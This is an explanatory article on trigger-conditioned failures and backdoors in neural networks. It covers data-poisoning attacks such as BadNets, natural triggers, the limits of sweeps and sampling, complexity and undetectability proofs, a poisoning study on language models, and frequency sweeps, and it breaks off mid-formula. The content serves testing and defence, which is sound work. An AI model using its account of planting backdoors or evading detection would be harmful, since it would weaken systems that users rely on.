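# Finding trigger-conditioned failures in neural networks through systematic input sweeps

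## What a trigger is, and why average accuracy misses it

A neural network can work well on ordinary inputs and still fail almost every time a particular stimulus appears, such as a small patch, a faint stripe pattern, a shift in colour or a rare word. Researchers in machine-learning security call such a stimulus a trigger, which is a fixed change to the input that makes a model fail on most inputs it is applied to. A trigger-conditioned failure is an error that appears reliably with the trigger and rarely without it. An attacker can create a trigger by tampering with a model, but triggers also occur in models that nobody tampered with. Testers look for both kinds by running the model at many settings of an input parameter, which is called a sweep. When there are too many settings to try, they use an optimisation algorithm to search for the trigger.

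In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a neural network to recognise US traffic signs, but to misclassify stop signs as speed-limit signs when a trigger such as a yellow square was present. When they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. It made the same mistake on 90.3% of the stop signs in test images with a yellow square pasted onto the sign. On images without the square, its average accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a normally trained network of the same design.

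The network here is a classifier, a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list (stop, speed limit and warning). Each image is a grid of pixel values, numbers that usually run from 0 to 255 and give the brightness of each colour at each point. From these the network computes a score for every label and returns the label with the highest score. The scores depend on the network's weights, internal numbers that training adjusts until the outputs match the labels on a large set of examples, the training data. Gu and colleagues planted their trigger in the training data by adding copies of images with the sticker superimposed and giving the copies a wrong label. After training, the network contained groups of neurons that became active only when the sticker was in the picture.

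### What a benchmark can register

Test accuracy is the share of correct answers on images held back from training. Suppose a test set has 10,000 images, and 5 of them contain a trigger that always works. The trigger can turn at most 5 correct answers into wrong ones, so accuracy falls by at most 0.05 percentage points, for example from 90.00% to 89.95%. It falls by less if the model would have got some of the five wrong anyway. This drop is smaller than the sampling noise, since the standard error of a 90% accuracy on 10,000 randomly drawn images is about 0.3 percentage points.

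If a trigger appears in a fraction p of the test images and causes errors in a fraction s of those, it lowers average accuracy by at most p × s. Because the average reflects only this product, a rare trigger that always causes an error can lower accuracy by the same amount as a common one that rarely does.

Often p is zero. In an experiment with handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. They had checked that this corner is dark in every ordinary image, so no standard test image could have exposed the trigger. They ran 90 versions of the attack, one for each pairing of a true digit with a wrong one. Error on ordinary images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in some versions it fell slightly. On images with the bright pixel, the network failed to output the attacker's chosen label at most 0.09% of the time.

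Trying a few odd inputs at random does not help much either. Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, trained face-recognition systems to respond to a particular accessory, such as glasses. Standard test accuracy did not fall, and a wrong pattern triggered the response 0% of the time.

Average accuracy is still a reasonable statistic for a model that will receive the same mix of inputs as its test set. It becomes unreliable when something raises p, such as an attacker using Post-it notes or a camera fault that adds the same stripes to every frame. If p reaches 1, the accuracy loss rises from 0.05 points to s.

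### Mask and pattern

A patch trigger has a compact description, which Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, write as

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · δ

Here x is the original image and x′ is the image with the trigger. The mask m and the pattern δ are grids of the same size as the image, and the multiplication is pixel by pixel. The mask sets where the pattern appears and how strongly. Where m is 0, the original pixel stays. Where m is 1, the pattern replaces it, and values in between mix the two. With an original pixel of 200, a pattern pixel of 40 and a mask value of 0.25, the result is 0.75 × 200 + 0.25 × 40 = 160.

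For a Post-it note, the mask is 1 on a small square and 0 everywhere else, and δ is yellow. For a faint cartoon laid over the whole picture, the mask has the same low value, say 0.2, at every pixel.

Other triggers need a more general notation, a function g that turns the input x into g(x), such as a colour filter or a rule that inserts a word into a sentence. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) describes how trigger design progressed from visible patches to blended patterns, changes in the frequency domain, and triggers that depend on the input. With input-dependent triggers, the altered pixels differ from image to image, and only the rule that generates them stays fixed.

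### Four conditions

Many errors are not trigger-conditioned failures, so it helps to have a test for the ones that are. *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a "backdoor vulnerability" by four properties, whether or not anyone planted it deliberately. Here f is the model, y is the true label, and L is a loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from a given label.

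1. Functionality: the model is accurate on ordinary inputs. The average of L(f(x), y) stays below a small threshold.
2. Exploitability: an input with the trigger gets the intended wrong label, y_t.
3. Trigger uniformity: the same g works on most inputs of the class under attack, or of all classes. One formula covers this condition and exploitability together, namely that the average of L(f(g(x)), y_t) over those inputs is small. An average can only be small if g succeeds nearly everywhere.
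4. Human perception stability: a person would give g(x) the same label as x.

A visible trigger can meet the fourth condition. Anyone can see the Post-it note, but a driver would still stop. This is the only condition that nobody can compute, because it requires a mathematical stand-in for human judgement. Tao and colleagues replace it with a limit on distance, such as how many pixels the trigger may change, so in practice the claim that a person would not be fooled usually rests on a size limit. The definition also leaves the thresholds open, so it does not settle whether a patch that works on 60% of images is a trigger or a nuisance.

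Even so, the conditions distinguish triggers from three things that people confuse with them. An adversarial example is an input with a small, often invisible change that makes a model misread it. It usually fails the uniformity condition, because the attacker computes the change for one image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) points out that every new image then requires a new optimisation with full knowledge of the model, whereas a known trigger can be reused without further computation.

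A universal adversarial perturbation is more like a trigger, and it satisfies uniformity because one small pattern, added to many different images, changes the model's answer on most of them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compute the pattern by going through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current pattern fails to change an image's label, they add the smallest extra change that would, then bring the total back within a size limit. With no pixel value shifted by more than 10, a single pattern changed the predicted label on 93.7% of 50,000 images for one network (VGG-F) and on 78.9% for another (GoogLeNet).

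Tao and colleagues still distinguish universal perturbations from triggers, because the perturbations aim at no particular label and the tight limit on every pixel excludes things like patches. The first reason is weaker in practice than it looks, because the perturbations pushed most images towards a few dominant labels even though the algorithm set no target. It seems more accurate to treat a universal perturbation as a narrow kind of trigger than as a separate phenomenon.

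General loss of quality is failure that doesn't depend on a trigger, such as a classifier misreading stop signs in all conditions. From outside, it can look like a triggered failure. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a multi-year US intelligence research programme on detecting planted triggers. False alarms were a major problem in the programme, and they often came from ordinary misclassification.

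The remedy is to test the same images with and without the suspected trigger, on more than one model. Gu and colleagues trained one network normally and another to mislabel every sign with the yellow square. The square lowered the first network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, which is ordinary degradation, and the second's from 86.4% to 1.3%, which is the effect of a trigger.

### Two meanings of "engineered"

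People call a trigger "engineered" if somebody computed the pattern or if somebody altered the model. Separating these two meanings gives three cases.

An ordinary stimulus can fool a clean model, one trained on untampered data by an ordinary procedure. In a hypothetical example from Reese and colleagues, a classifier of aerial photographs learns to associate playing fields with schools because the two nearly always appear together in its training data. It then classifies a military base with a soccer field as a school. An adversary who knew this could disguise a base by building a soccer field on it.

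A computed pattern can also fool a model whose training nobody has tampered with. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed black and white stickers that made such a model, a road-sign classifier, read a stop sign as "Speed Limit 45". They optimised one pattern to produce the wrong label across views of stop signs at various distances, angles and light levels, using a mask to confine the change to graffiti-like shapes on the sign. The stickers worked in 100% of the laboratory images and in 84.8% of the video frames taken from a moving car.

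Finally, a model can respond to a pattern because someone trained it to, as with the Post-it note. In both experiments, something stuck to a stop sign caused the same classification error. But Gu and colleagues controlled the training, so they could pick any sticker, whereas Eykholt and colleagues had to find a pattern to which an existing model was already vulnerable.

The literature tends to call the first two cases natural, even when the trigger is a sticker produced by an optimiser. A natural trigger is any trigger that works on a clean model. A planted trigger is one that a poisoned model responds to because someone altered its training data or weights for that purpose, and the resulting weakness is called a backdoor or trojan.

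Terminology varies between papers. Reese and colleagues prefer "natural vulnerability" to "natural trojan" because "trojan" implies intent. Tao and colleagues used the term "natural backdoors" in their 2022 preprint and "inherent backdoors" in the 2024 version, where they report finding at least one in every clean model they examined. In *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues use "natural" for planted triggers that only look natural, such as reflections in glass.

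Ordinary stimuli can be hard to distinguish from computed ones, particularly in text. In a clean model that judges whether film reviews are favourable, Tao and colleagues found that inserting the word "tomatoes" could flip the verdict on 90% of test reviews. The word is ordinary, but they found it by computation. The distinction between clean and poisoned models is firmer, at least for someone who knows how the model was made, but whether their triggers differ in kind remains disputed.

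Modern work on planted triggers dates from 2017, when the Post-it note and glasses attacks both appeared. In *Trojaning attack on neural networks*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) instead computed a trigger from an existing network and then retrained the network to respond to it. Their paper began as a 2017 technical report.

### Two measures of success

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of inputs for which a trigger makes the model give the intended wrong answer. Fool ratio is the share whose predicted label changes at all. For example, a model might correctly read 100 photographs of stop signs. After a sticker meant to produce "speed limit" is added to each, it might read 60 as speed limit, 30 as warning and 10 still as stop. The ASR would be 60% and the fool ratio 90%.

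The gap matters when comparing published results. Tao and colleagues found a patch of about 22 × 22 pixels, roughly 1% of the picture, that made a clean VGG16 network assign one chosen label to 93.82% of 50,000 test photographs. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report a similar figure, 93.7%, but theirs is a fool ratio, which counts a change to any other label. The patch causes a much more specific failure, because it moves nearly all images to one label out of a thousand.

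Both measures can count the wrong cases as successes. Abbasi and colleagues define ASR as the probability that an input with the trigger receives the target label. Read literally, this definition includes images that already had that label. With three equally common kinds of sign and an accurate model, a sticker that does nothing would score about 33%. A careful tester therefore first removes the images that belong to the target class. Fool ratio avoids this problem and needs no true labels, since it only compares the model's answers before and after the trigger is added. But it also counts a change from a wrong answer to a right one as a success.

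### What makes up a sweep

Designing a sweep means choosing which parameter to vary, over what range, in what steps, and what measure defines a failure. Suppose the parameter is the position of a yellow square 22 pixels wide on an image 224 pixels wide and high. The square fits in 203 positions across and 203 down, so a sweep in steps of one pixel tests 41,209 positions, while one in steps of 11 pixels tests 361. The coarser sweep can miss a trigger that works only in certain places, as in the models the TrojAI programme built in which a patch worked only on one part of the image.

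The parameter can also be spatial frequency, the number of times a wave of light and dark repeats across and down the image. In *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, Tsuzuku and Sato (2018) added waves to a small batch of images, one frequency at a time, and recorded the fool ratio for each to map which frequencies fooled a network. When they changed individual pixels instead, the fool ratio was almost 0% in every setting. A tester who swept only pixels would therefore have passed networks that a faint stripe pattern could fool.

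## How many inputs a sweep must test, and what no sweep can rule out

Stripe patterns are one of the few kinds of trigger that a tester can try in full. A wave on a 32 × 32 pixel image can repeat at 32 rates across and 32 rates down, which gives 1,024 frequencies. All but four of these have a mirror image that produces the same stripes, which leaves 1,020/2 + 4 = 514 distinct patterns. Testing each pattern on 1,000 images takes 514,000 runs of the model. Trying ten wave strengths and eight crest positions for each pattern raises the count to only about 41,000 patterns.

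Patches are harder to sweep. A patch of 3 × 3 pixels, each black or white, has 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns and fits in 30 × 30 = 900 positions, which gives 460,800 cases and is still feasible. In full colour, each pixel has three brightness values with 256 levels each, so the nine pixels have 27 values and 256²⁷, or about 10⁶⁵, possible patterns at a single position. A computer testing a billion patches a second would need about 3 × 10⁴⁸ years to test them all. For a colour patch of 22 × 22 pixels, the size that Tao and colleagues found to work on a clean network, the count has about 3,500 digits.

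A sweep is therefore possible only after someone assumes a form for the trigger, and it can find only triggers of that form. Suppose a tester instead tries only patches of a single colour, with eight levels each of red, green and blue. That makes 8³ = 512 colours in 900 positions, or 460,800 cases again. This sweep would include a small yellow square like the one Gu and colleagues planted, which the black-and-white sweep would not, but it would miss every checkerboard.

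### What zero failures means

When there are too many cases to try them all, a tester can draw some at random. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance drops below 5% once p exceeds roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. For 10,000 tests, that limit is 0.03%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons reporting a series of more than 30 patients without complications.

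The limit applies only to the distribution the tester sampled. If the 10,000 tests were ordinary road photographs, it doesn't cover stop signs with Post-it notes on them, and the network could fail on every one. Even a modest change in the mix of inputs can undo a guarantee. *Available Guardrails* (2026) reports this for classifiers that may decline to answer. In one dataset of user requests, 6.25% of the evaluation pool was out of scope. When that share rose to 30%, an acceptance rule that nobody had updated was right on only 75.3% of the requests it accepted.

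Sampling the triggers themselves has a different weakness, which is that it can miss rare triggers. If a tester tries a million random full-colour 3 × 3 patches and none works, then fewer than about 3 in a million such patches work. But an attacker needs only one, and since there are about 10⁶⁵ possible patches, up to about 3 × 10⁵⁹ could still work.

Testing many settings in one sweep also makes it more likely that at least one result will be wrong by chance. The usual correction divides the allowed 5% chance of a false conclusion by the number of tests. *ShiftGuard* (2026) divides it across 315 tests, so each test needs 171 examples without an error to certify an error rate below 5%, compared with 59 for a single test. The correction remains valid when every test reuses the same images, so a sweep doesn't need new images for each setting.

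The number of images needed also grows slowly as the number of candidates increases. To show that none of the 460,800 black-and-white patches fools half or more of the images, a tester needs only 24 randomly chosen images, or about 11 million runs in total, provided that no patch fools any of the 24. If patches fool a few images for ordinary reasons, the tester needs more images, but not vastly more. Because a trigger works on most inputs, checking one candidate takes few runs, and the total number of runs depends mainly on the number of candidates.

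When a model makes many different rare errors, the tester also wants to know how likely the next input is to reveal a new kind of failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) points out that, without assumptions about the inputs, any upper limit set on this probability before testing would have to be 100%, because there could be a huge number of kinds of failure, each very rare. It proposes recalculating the limit as results come in and stopping when it falls below a chosen threshold. This method still assumes that the test inputs are independent draws from one distribution.

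### Between the grid points

Angles, hues and brightness levels vary continuously, so a sweep can test them only at intervals. Suppose a model fails only when an image's hue shifts by 42° to 48°. A sweep in steps of 10° tests 40° and 50° and misses the failure. If the failing range has width w and the step h is larger than w, a grid with a random starting point hits the range with probability w/h, which is 60% here. A step of 6° would always hit it and would take 60 tests to cover the full circle. If the failure depends on three parameters, with an equally narrow range in each, the sweep needs 60³ = 216,000 tests, and with five it needs about 780 million.

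A tester can rule out more if the model's output changes gradually with its input. A function is Lipschitz with constant K if moving the input by a distance d never changes the output by more than K × d. Suppose the score for a wrong label is Lipschitz with K = 0.02 per degree, and a sweep in steps of 10° finds no score above 0.3. Every untested angle is within 5° of a tested one, so the score cannot exceed 0.3 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.4 anywhere in the range.

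Smoothness also permits a coarse-to-fine search, which runs most of its tests where the worst case could still be. *Derivative-Free Global Optimization Algorithms* (2019) describes one such algorithm, DIRECT, short for "dividing rectangles". For an angle between 0° and 90°, DIRECT tests the centre, 45°, and splits the range into thirds. It then tests the centres of the outer thirds, 15° and 75°, and keeps dividing the intervals that look most promising, judging by their width and the score at their centre. It does not require a value for K. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) adapts DIRECT to look for the geometric transformation of an image that a network handles worst.

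*Global Continuous Optimization with Error Bound and Fast Convergence* (2016) notes that without some assumption of this kind, no number of tests guarantees getting close to the worst case. Even for smooth functions, DIRECT guarantees this only as the number of tests goes to infinity. Most modern networks do have Lipschitz scores, but the Lipschitz constant K can be so large that the guarantee is of little use, and someone planting a trigger has good reason to make the response abrupt. A coarse-to-fine search has to follow the scores rather than the predicted label, because the label jumps from one value to another.

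### Testing every pair

Some failures need several conditions at once, such as blur and dim light, and the number of combinations then becomes the problem. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) gives the example of three image changes (scale, contrast and blur) at six levels each, which make 6³ = 216 combinations, or 916 if the order of the changes matters.

A covering array is a list of tests that includes every combination of values for any two parameters, or any three, without including every combination of all of them. Four tests are enough to cover all pairs of three yes-or-no conditions:

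| Test | Blur | Dim light | Sticker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no. Testing every combination of all three columns would take eight tests, so the reduction here is small, but it grows quickly. For the three image changes at six levels each, 36 tests cover every pair of settings, while covering every full combination takes 216. In a software example with four parameters (operating system, browser, network and database), *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) covers all valid pairs with 9 of the 34 valid tests.

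The four tests in the table would miss a failure that needs blur, dim light and a sticker together. In ordinary software this is an acceptable risk. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a summary from the US standards agency NIST, reports that one or two parameters cause most software failures. It also reports that in several studies, testing all combinations of four to six parameters caught every fault that exhaustive testing caught. NIST's *Combinatorial testing* reports that the agency's researchers have never seen a failure that needed more than six.

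There is no reason to expect the same of a patch. A trigger that needs nine particular pixels is a nine-way combination even in black and white, and covering all nine-way combinations of those pixels means testing all 512 patterns. In full colour, the nine pixels have 27 colour values, and covering just the six-way combinations of those values would take at least 256⁶, or about 3 × 10¹⁴, tests. Covering arrays are better suited to a few broad conditions, such as weather, lighting and viewing angle. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) uses them for such discrete settings and adds a search over the continuous ones.

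Covering arrays can still miss many failures. In *M³-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) tested four models that answer questions about images. They combined five kinds of image damage with five kinds of typing error, each at four strengths, and ran all 400 combinations on 1,500 questions. For the two Qwen models, 26–29% of the questions answered correctly under each change alone failed under at least one combination, although fewer than 0.6% of the individual joint tests failed. Covering arrays of 25 tests, which included every pair of settings, found only 53–57% of the vulnerable questions. With the same number of tests, starting with the strongest changes found 65–68%, and an order learned from other models' failures found about 80%.

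These were mostly weaknesses of particular questions rather than triggers. For both Qwen models, the worst pairing was blur with keyboard typos, which caused errors in about 4% of eligible cases for one model and 2.4% for the other. A combination that caused errors on most questions would have been much easier to notice, but only if the array included it.

Arif and colleagues try to predict the results of untested combinations instead. If a model gets 90%, 80% and 70% of images right under three separate changes, and the changes act independently, it should get 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% right under all three. Since changes often interact, they train a second model on tests with one or two changes and use it to predict results with three or four. It estimated overall robustness with less than 7% error, using 60–80% fewer runs. This method works well for estimating an average but poorly for finding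 a trigger that appears only when three changes coincide, because the simpler tests would show no sign of it.

### A patch that works on every image

Someone who has the network's weights might hope to skip the sweep and compute directly whether a trigger exists. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proved in September 2026 that this is extremely hard in the worst case. The result concerns ReLU networks, whose units output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. The problem specifies such a network, the pixels that the patch covers, a finite list of values those pixels may take, a set of allowed images and a target label. The question is then whether

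there is a patch τ such that, for all allowed images x, the network gives the target label to x with τ pasted on.

Wurm proved that this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. An easier problem is finding an adversarial example for one image. Anyone can check a proposed example by running the network on it and looking at the label. Problems whose "yes" answers have evidence that can be checked quickly, in time polynomial in the size of the problem, form the class NP. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) proves that finding an adversarial example for a ReLU classifier is NP-complete, or as hard as any problem in NP. Proving that none exists is complete for coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have quickly checkable evidence.

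A single image on which a proposed trigger patch fails is enough to reject it, but verifying that the patch works on every image is coNP-complete. Searching for a patch adds another layer, because the question becomes whether there is a patch such that, for all images, the patch works. Σ₂ᵖ is the class of problems with this "there is … such that for all …" structure, and a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem is as hard as any problem in the class.

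Wurm's proof converts logic puzzles of this form into networks. The patch pixels encode the first player's choices, and the other pixels encode the opponent's. The network outputs the target label when the first player wins. A program that could always decide whether a trigger exists could therefore solve all such puzzles.

Verifiers are programs that prove a network's label stays the same under any small change to an image. A tester cannot build a complete trigger detector by calling a verifier a polynomial number of times, unless the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly hard problem classes, collapses, which most theorists believe it does not.

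It is unclear how much this matters for real networks. A worst-case theorem shows that some networks are hard to check, and the ones in the proof were built to encode puzzles. Networks trained on photographs may be much easier, and Wurm makes the same point about individual instances. If the patch has only 512 possible patterns, trying them all is easy, and the only hard part is covering all images. A sweep avoids this by checking a sample of images.

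The problem also requires a trigger to work on all inputs, while the usual definition requires only most. A patch that fails on one image in a billion would not count. Wurm leaves the versions that require success on only a proportion of inputs as open problems.

It is also unknown whether the problem stays as hard when pixels can take any real value. Wurm constructed a small case with black-and-white patch pixels in which a mid-grey pixel acts as a trigger, although neither black nor white does. Optimised searches usually treat pixel values as continuous, which Wurm suggests may be why they sometimes report triggers that nobody planted. The effect is probably weaker in real images, where 256 levels per pixel leave much smaller gaps between allowed values. A trigger that works on a real image in a clean model is still a genuine weakness, and the theorem applies to it as it does to a planted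 one.

### Backdoors that queries cannot reveal

A stronger limit applies when an attacker supplies the model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on past applications, but the company might have kept a secret key that shows how to change a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves it.

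"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that, if one-way functions exist, a backdoor activated with a secret key can be planted under any training procedure, and no efficient tester can detect it by queries. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on such functions, though nobody has proved that they exist. A query means submitting an input and seeing the output. An efficient tester is any algorithm, including a randomised one, whose running time is polynomial in a security parameter that the attacker can raise. The probability that such a tester reaches different verdicts on the backdoored model and a normally trained one shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in that parameter. Without the key, the tester cannot feasibly find even one input on which the two models' outputs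 differ.

Every practical sweep is a tester of this kind, whether it uses a grid, a covering array, random inputs or a search that adapts to earlier outputs. It would almost certainly return the same results on a model with this backdoor as on the clean model. A finer grid or a bigger computer would not change that, because the attacker can choose a larger security parameter.

The change that activates the theorem's backdoor depends on both the input and the secret key, so there is no fixed patch for a tester to find. Some other planted triggers are still detectable. For example, a yellow square that works on every stop sign is easy to find by sweeping small coloured squares. The theorem does not show how common triggers are in models that nobody tampered with.

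It also does not cover a tester who can inspect the weights, which might well expose the backdoor. For that case, Goldwasser and colleagues have a separate result about simple networks with a single hidden layer of randomly chosen cosine functions. Assuming that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, no efficient tester can detect the backdoor in these networks, even with the full weights and training data. The trigger here is an ordinary one, a fixed pattern that the attacker adds to any input, and sweeps fail because there are too many candidate patterns. However, training never adjusts the hidden layer in these networks, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether such a backdoor could survive the usual training of all layers.

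Most of the planted triggers that researchers study come from poisoned training data, which makes them harder for an attacker to hide. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence the model only through the labels of training examples. If a model can learn the trigger rule from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot plant it this way. In experiments on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker's and defender's success rose together when the rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance when it was not. But the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, perhaps collected after an incident, and a tester sweeping a new model has none.

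## Sweeps over spatial frequency

Sweeps over spatial frequency, the number of times a wave repeats across and down the image, have found triggers in networks that no one had tampered with. A wave that repeats three times across and not at all down makes three light and three dark vertical bands with soft edges. If it also repeats three times down, the bands run diagonally. On an image 32 pixels wide, the finest stripes alternate from one pixel to the next, so they repeat 16 times.

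The Fourier transform splits any image into a sum of such waves, each with its own strength and position. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and shading, while high frequencies carry edges, fine texture and grain. In ordinary photographs, the low frequencies are by far the strongest.

### Why convolutions single out waves

Most image classifiers of the 2010s were convolutional networks. A convolutional layer computes each output value as a weighted sum of a small neighbourhood of pixels, using the same weights, called the kernel, at every position. Its output is a sum of copies of the input, each shifted and multiplied by a weight. Adding such copies of a wave gives a wave of the same frequency, so a convolution can strengthen, weaken or shift a wave but cannot change its frequency.

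Suppose a convolutional layer applies the kernel (−1, 2, −1) to a row of eight pixels joined into a ring, so that the last pixel is next to the first. Each output is twice the pixel's own value minus the values of its two neighbours. The finest wave alternates between +1 and −1, repeating four times around the ring, so its frequency is 4. The output is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 where the pixel is +1 and −4 where it is −1, so the layer multiplies this wave by 4. A flat row of ones has frequency 0 and gives −1 + 2 − 1 = 0. In general, the layer multiplies a wave of frequency k by 2 − 2cos(2πk/8).

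| Frequency | After one layer | After two layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | × 0 | × 0 |
| 1 | × 0.59 | × 0.34 |
| 2 | × 2 | × 4 |
| 3 | × 3.41 | × 11.66 |
| 4 | × 4 | × 16 |

A second layer with the same kernel multiplies each wave by its factor again, so the factors square. The frequency-4 wave has grown twice as much as the frequency-2 wave after one layer, and four times as much after two. After ten layers, the ratio would be 1,024.

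A pattern that mixes frequencies grows less than the fastest-growing wave. The usual measure of a pattern's size is its ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of its squared values. A change of 1 to a single pixel has norm 1 and contains every frequency equally. One layer turns it into 2 at that pixel and −1 at each neighbour, so its norm becomes √6, or about 2.4. After two layers, the norm is about 8.4. A frequency-4 wave that also starts with norm 1 reaches norm 4 after one layer and 16 after two.

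Tsuzuku and Sato proved a general version of this for any stack of convolutional layers with nothing else between them, assuming that the image edges wrap around like the ring. There is always a single wave, with some mix of strengths across the colour channels, that changes the output as much as any input change of the same norm can. This is because the stack handles each frequency separately. At each frequency, a small matrix converts the wave's strengths in red, green and blue into its strengths in the output channels, and adding layers multiplies these matrices together. The result also covers normalisation layers, which rescale each channel, and a convolution with a skip connection, which adds the layer's input to its output.

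This is more complicated in real networks, where many layers compute an output only at every second pixel. On the ring, that turns +1, −1, +1, −1 into +1, +1, so the finest wave can't be distinguished from a flat change. Tsuzuku and Sato showed that the most sensitive direction for such a layer is a combination of the few waves that it makes indistinguishable. The same holds for average pooling, which replaces a block of values with their mean.

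The theorem does not cover nonlinear steps. A ReLU sets negative values to zero, so it turns +1, −1, +1, −1 into +1, 0, +1, 0, which is half the original wave plus a constant 0.5. This moves some of the wave from frequency 4 to frequency 0, and in a real image the amount moved depends on the rest of the image. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each block, also mixes frequencies. In addition, the theorem describes how much the network's internal values change, and they can change a lot without altering the label. For real networks, the theorem therefore gives only a reason to suspect that waves trigger failures, and a sweep is needed to test this.

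### Adding one wave at a time

Tsuzuku and Sato measured the fool ratio for each frequency using the same wave in all three colour channels, with its crests always in the same place. Moving the stripes sideways should make little difference because a convolution treats all positions alike, so a tester can probably skip other crest positions. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 25,090 distinct stripe patterns, and testing each on 100 images would take about 2.5 million runs. The method needs only the predicted labels, so anyone who can submit images to a model can use it.

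Their main experiment used four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They picked the frequency with the highest average fool ratio across the networks and added the same wave at that frequency to every image. Strength means the largest change to any pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Added pattern | Strength | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | DenseNet |
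|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 10 | 8.2% | 8.5% | 11.5% | 9.5% |
| One fixed wave | 10 | 34.6% | 38.7% | 49.7% | 36.8% |
| Universal perturbation | 10 | 45.5% | 49.7% | 64.8% | 56.0% |
| Random noise | 20 | 14.9% | 16.1% | 19.7% | 16.7% |
| One fixed wave | 20 | 62.3% | 68.5% | 76.3% | 63.5% |

At strength 20 the wave changes most answers on all four networks, so it is a trigger by the usual definition. At strength 10 it changes just under half of the answers on VGG16 and well under half on the others, but that is still more than random noise changes at strength 20.

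Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the universal perturbations in the table. These perturbations fool the networks on more images than the wave does, but finding one requires access to a network's internals and setting about 150,000 pixel values, while the wave requires choosing only two numbers. Their fool ratios are lower here than in the original experiments because Tsuzuku and Sato applied them to newly trained networks. Squaring off the wave, so that every pixel changes by the full amount up or down, raised the fool ratio on GoogLeNet from 34.6% to 44.1% at strength 10. The gain on the other networks was at most four percentage points.

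The results were stronger on the smaller images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are sets of 32 × 32 photographs in 10 and 100 categories. At strength 10, the best wave for each network changed 51–82% of labels on CIFAR-10 and 72–96% on CIFAR-100, while random noise changed 5–8% and 13–26%. Hundreds of frequencies were effective.

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the best wave changed at most 0.4% of the answers of three networks, even at strength 30. Tsuzuku and Sato suspect that the digits are so easy and uniform that the networks learn the true signal better. The wave changed 90.2% of the answers of a fourth network, a Wide ResNet, but random noise alone changed 55.8%, so that network was fragile in general. For a VGG network trained on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the wave and the noise each changed 0.0% of the answers. The network may have been robust, but one that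 gave every image the same label would get the same result.

As a control, they repeated the sweep on fully connected networks, in which every unit has a separate weight for every pixel. These had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, and in most cases no frequency stood out. This supports the idea that convolution is the cause, but not conclusively, because such networks are much shallower than most of the convolutional ones and usually less accurate on photographs.

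The near-zero fool ratio for single pixels is better evidence on small images than on large ones. On a 32 × 32 image, turning one pixel fully bright produces a change with a norm of at most 1.7 over the three channels, and a wave of strength 10 has a norm of about 1.5. These sizes are similar, so the difference in effect must come from the shape of the change. On ImageNet, a wave of strength 20 has a norm of about 21, more than ten times the maximum for a single pixel, so the comparison there is weak evidence about shape.

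The fool ratio also varied smoothly from one frequency to the next. To see why, Tsuzuku and Sato trained single layers with 3 × 3 kernels to respond as strongly as possible to one chosen frequency. These layers responded strongly to nearby frequencies too, because a kernel three pixels wide is too small to distinguish similar waves. A tester can therefore scan a coarse grid of frequencies, then search more finely only where the fool ratio is high. An optimiser can also combine many waves into a trigger for a clean model.

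### Fourier heat maps

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, ran a similar sweep independently and presented the results as Fourier heat maps. A Fourier heat map is a grid with one cell per frequency, coloured by the model's error rate when a wave of that frequency is present. They computed each altered image as

X̃ = X + r · v · U

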